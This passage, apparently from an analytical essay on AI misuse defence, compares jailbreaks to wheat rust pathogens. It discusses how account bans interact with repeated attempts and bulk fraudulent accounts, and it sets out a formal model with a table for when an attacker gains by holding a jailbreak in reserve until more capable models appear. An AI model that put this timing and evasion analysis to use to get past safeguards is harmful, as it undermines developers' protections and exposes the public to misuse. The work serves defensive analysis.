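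0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. With bans, a better defence that cut the chance of success per attempt by 70% would lower the 9% to about 3%, and the attacker couldn't make up the difference by trying more often from the same account. Monitoring therefore restores much of the value that partial defences lose when attackers can keep trying.

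An attacker with ten accounts would still have about a 61% chance at the original rate, and some operations have far more. CyberScoop reports that one campaign to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That campaign wasn't trying to get weapons instructions, but it shows that a well-funded group can replace banned accounts in bulk. Bans also don't stop someone who practises on a downloaded model.

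### Attacks held in reserve

An attacker can keep a jailbreak secret until a more capable model comes out, whereas a rust spore can't save its ability to infect a resistant wheat for a more valuable harvest. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of when waiting would benefit the attacker.

The attacker has one working jailbreak and waits Δ months before using it. During that time somebody else may find and report it, or the developer may improve the safeguards. The jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so its chance of still working halves every *h* months. Meanwhile AI capabilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. If the jailbreak would bring in $100 today, it would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Counting today's value as 1, the expected value of waiting is:

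*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay is where this stops rising. Its derivative is:

*U*′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × [1/τ − (ln 2/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)]

In the square brackets, 1/τ is the benefit of waiting a little longer for a better model, and the rest is the cost of risking the jailbreak for longer. The two are equal when 1 + Δ/τ = *h*/(τ ln 2), which gives:

best delay = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

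The post takes τ as 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. With an illustrative half-life of six months, the best delay is 8.7 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months:

| Delay in months | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 79% | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| 4.4 | 60% | 2.02 | 1.22 |
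| 8 | 40% | 2.86 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 25% | 3.79 | 0.95 |

Waiting for the best moment raises the attacker's expected value by only 22% and carries a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. An attacker who is impatient, short of money or worried about rivals might reasonably attack at once.

The incentive to wait is much stronger for jailbreaks that last. The post cites an estimate that secret software flaws typically survive for about five years before being disclosed. With a half-life that long, the best delay would be almost seven years, and the expected value would be nearly eight times today's. If the half-life were under three months, attackers would gain nothing by waiting. Fast patching could therefore bring attacks into the open sooner, as well as limit how long they work.

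These results depend heavily on how the attacker's gain grows with capability. If the gain doubled with every doubling of capability, waiting longer would always be better when *h* was longer than τ, so the attacker's best strategy in the model would be never to use the jailbreak. If the gain levelled off, the best delay would be shorter. The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards when they discover attacks. The post describes it as reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

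Even so, a quiet period is harder to interpret if attackers may be waiting. Anthropic's September report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of it involved Fable or Mythos. Perhaps the safeguards worked, or weaker models were good enough for the attackers. Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and some attackers may be waiting. Fable was also publicly available for only about two of those nine months. A sample of rust is easier to interpret, because pathologists can grow it and see which varieties it infects.

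Paying people to reveal their best attacks is more informative than counting incidents. In the six-month example, someone who cared only about money would sell a jailbreak to the developer rather than wait if the payment were more than 1.22 times what misusing it would earn today. A state intelligence service probably wouldn't sell at any price a developer would offer.

### Do unused attacks disappear?

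Pathogens sometimes lose the ability to overcome a resistance gene after farmers stop growing it. *Tracking costs of virulence in natural populations of the wheat pathogen* (Bahri, Kaltz and colleagues, 2009) tested this with pairs of nearly identical yellow rust strains. In each pair, one strain could overcome an additional resistance gene, which the wheat in the experiment didn't carry. The researchers started with equal amounts of both strains and measured their shares at the end of the season.

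Strains with the unneeded ability to overcome *Yr4* or *Yr6* typically fell from half the population to 20–30%, a disadvantage the researchers estimated at 17–24%. But three of the four strains that could overcome *Yr9* did better than their partners, apparently because they produced more spores.

The history of the fungus in France was also mixed. The ability to overcome *Yr6* became less common three times when farmers stopped growing varieties with that gene. But every current strain could still overcome *Yr4* and *Yr9*, though neither ability helped it on most French wheat. Yellow rust there reproduced by copying itself, so an unneeded ability could spread along with a useful one in the same strain.

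Other pathogens also keep abilities they don't need. *Pathogen Populations Evolve to Greater Race Complexity in Agricultural Systems* found that such abilities do the barley scald fungus little harm, so the fungus can accumulate them after farmers stop using the matching resistance genes. *Adaptation to resistant hosts increases fitness on susceptible hosts* reports that potato cyst nematodes even did better on susceptible potatoes after adapting to resistant ones.

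Even where the ability to overcome an old resistance gene does become rare, breeders may gain little by bringing the gene back. If a strain with that ability fell from 50% to 25% of the population in one season and the same disadvantage continued, its share would be down to about 1% after four seasons. But if farmers then sowed the old gene widely enough to give that strain a tenfold advantage, it would be back in the majority within two generations.

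A jailbreak saved in a file has no such disadvantage. It may make a model's answers worse, but that jailbreak tax applies only when an attacker uses it. Old jailbreaks stop working when developers patch them or change their models, though not always, as the public DeepSeek jailbreak showed. A developer who wants to reduce false positives by removing an old patch should retest the old attack before doing so, because somebody has probably kept a copy.
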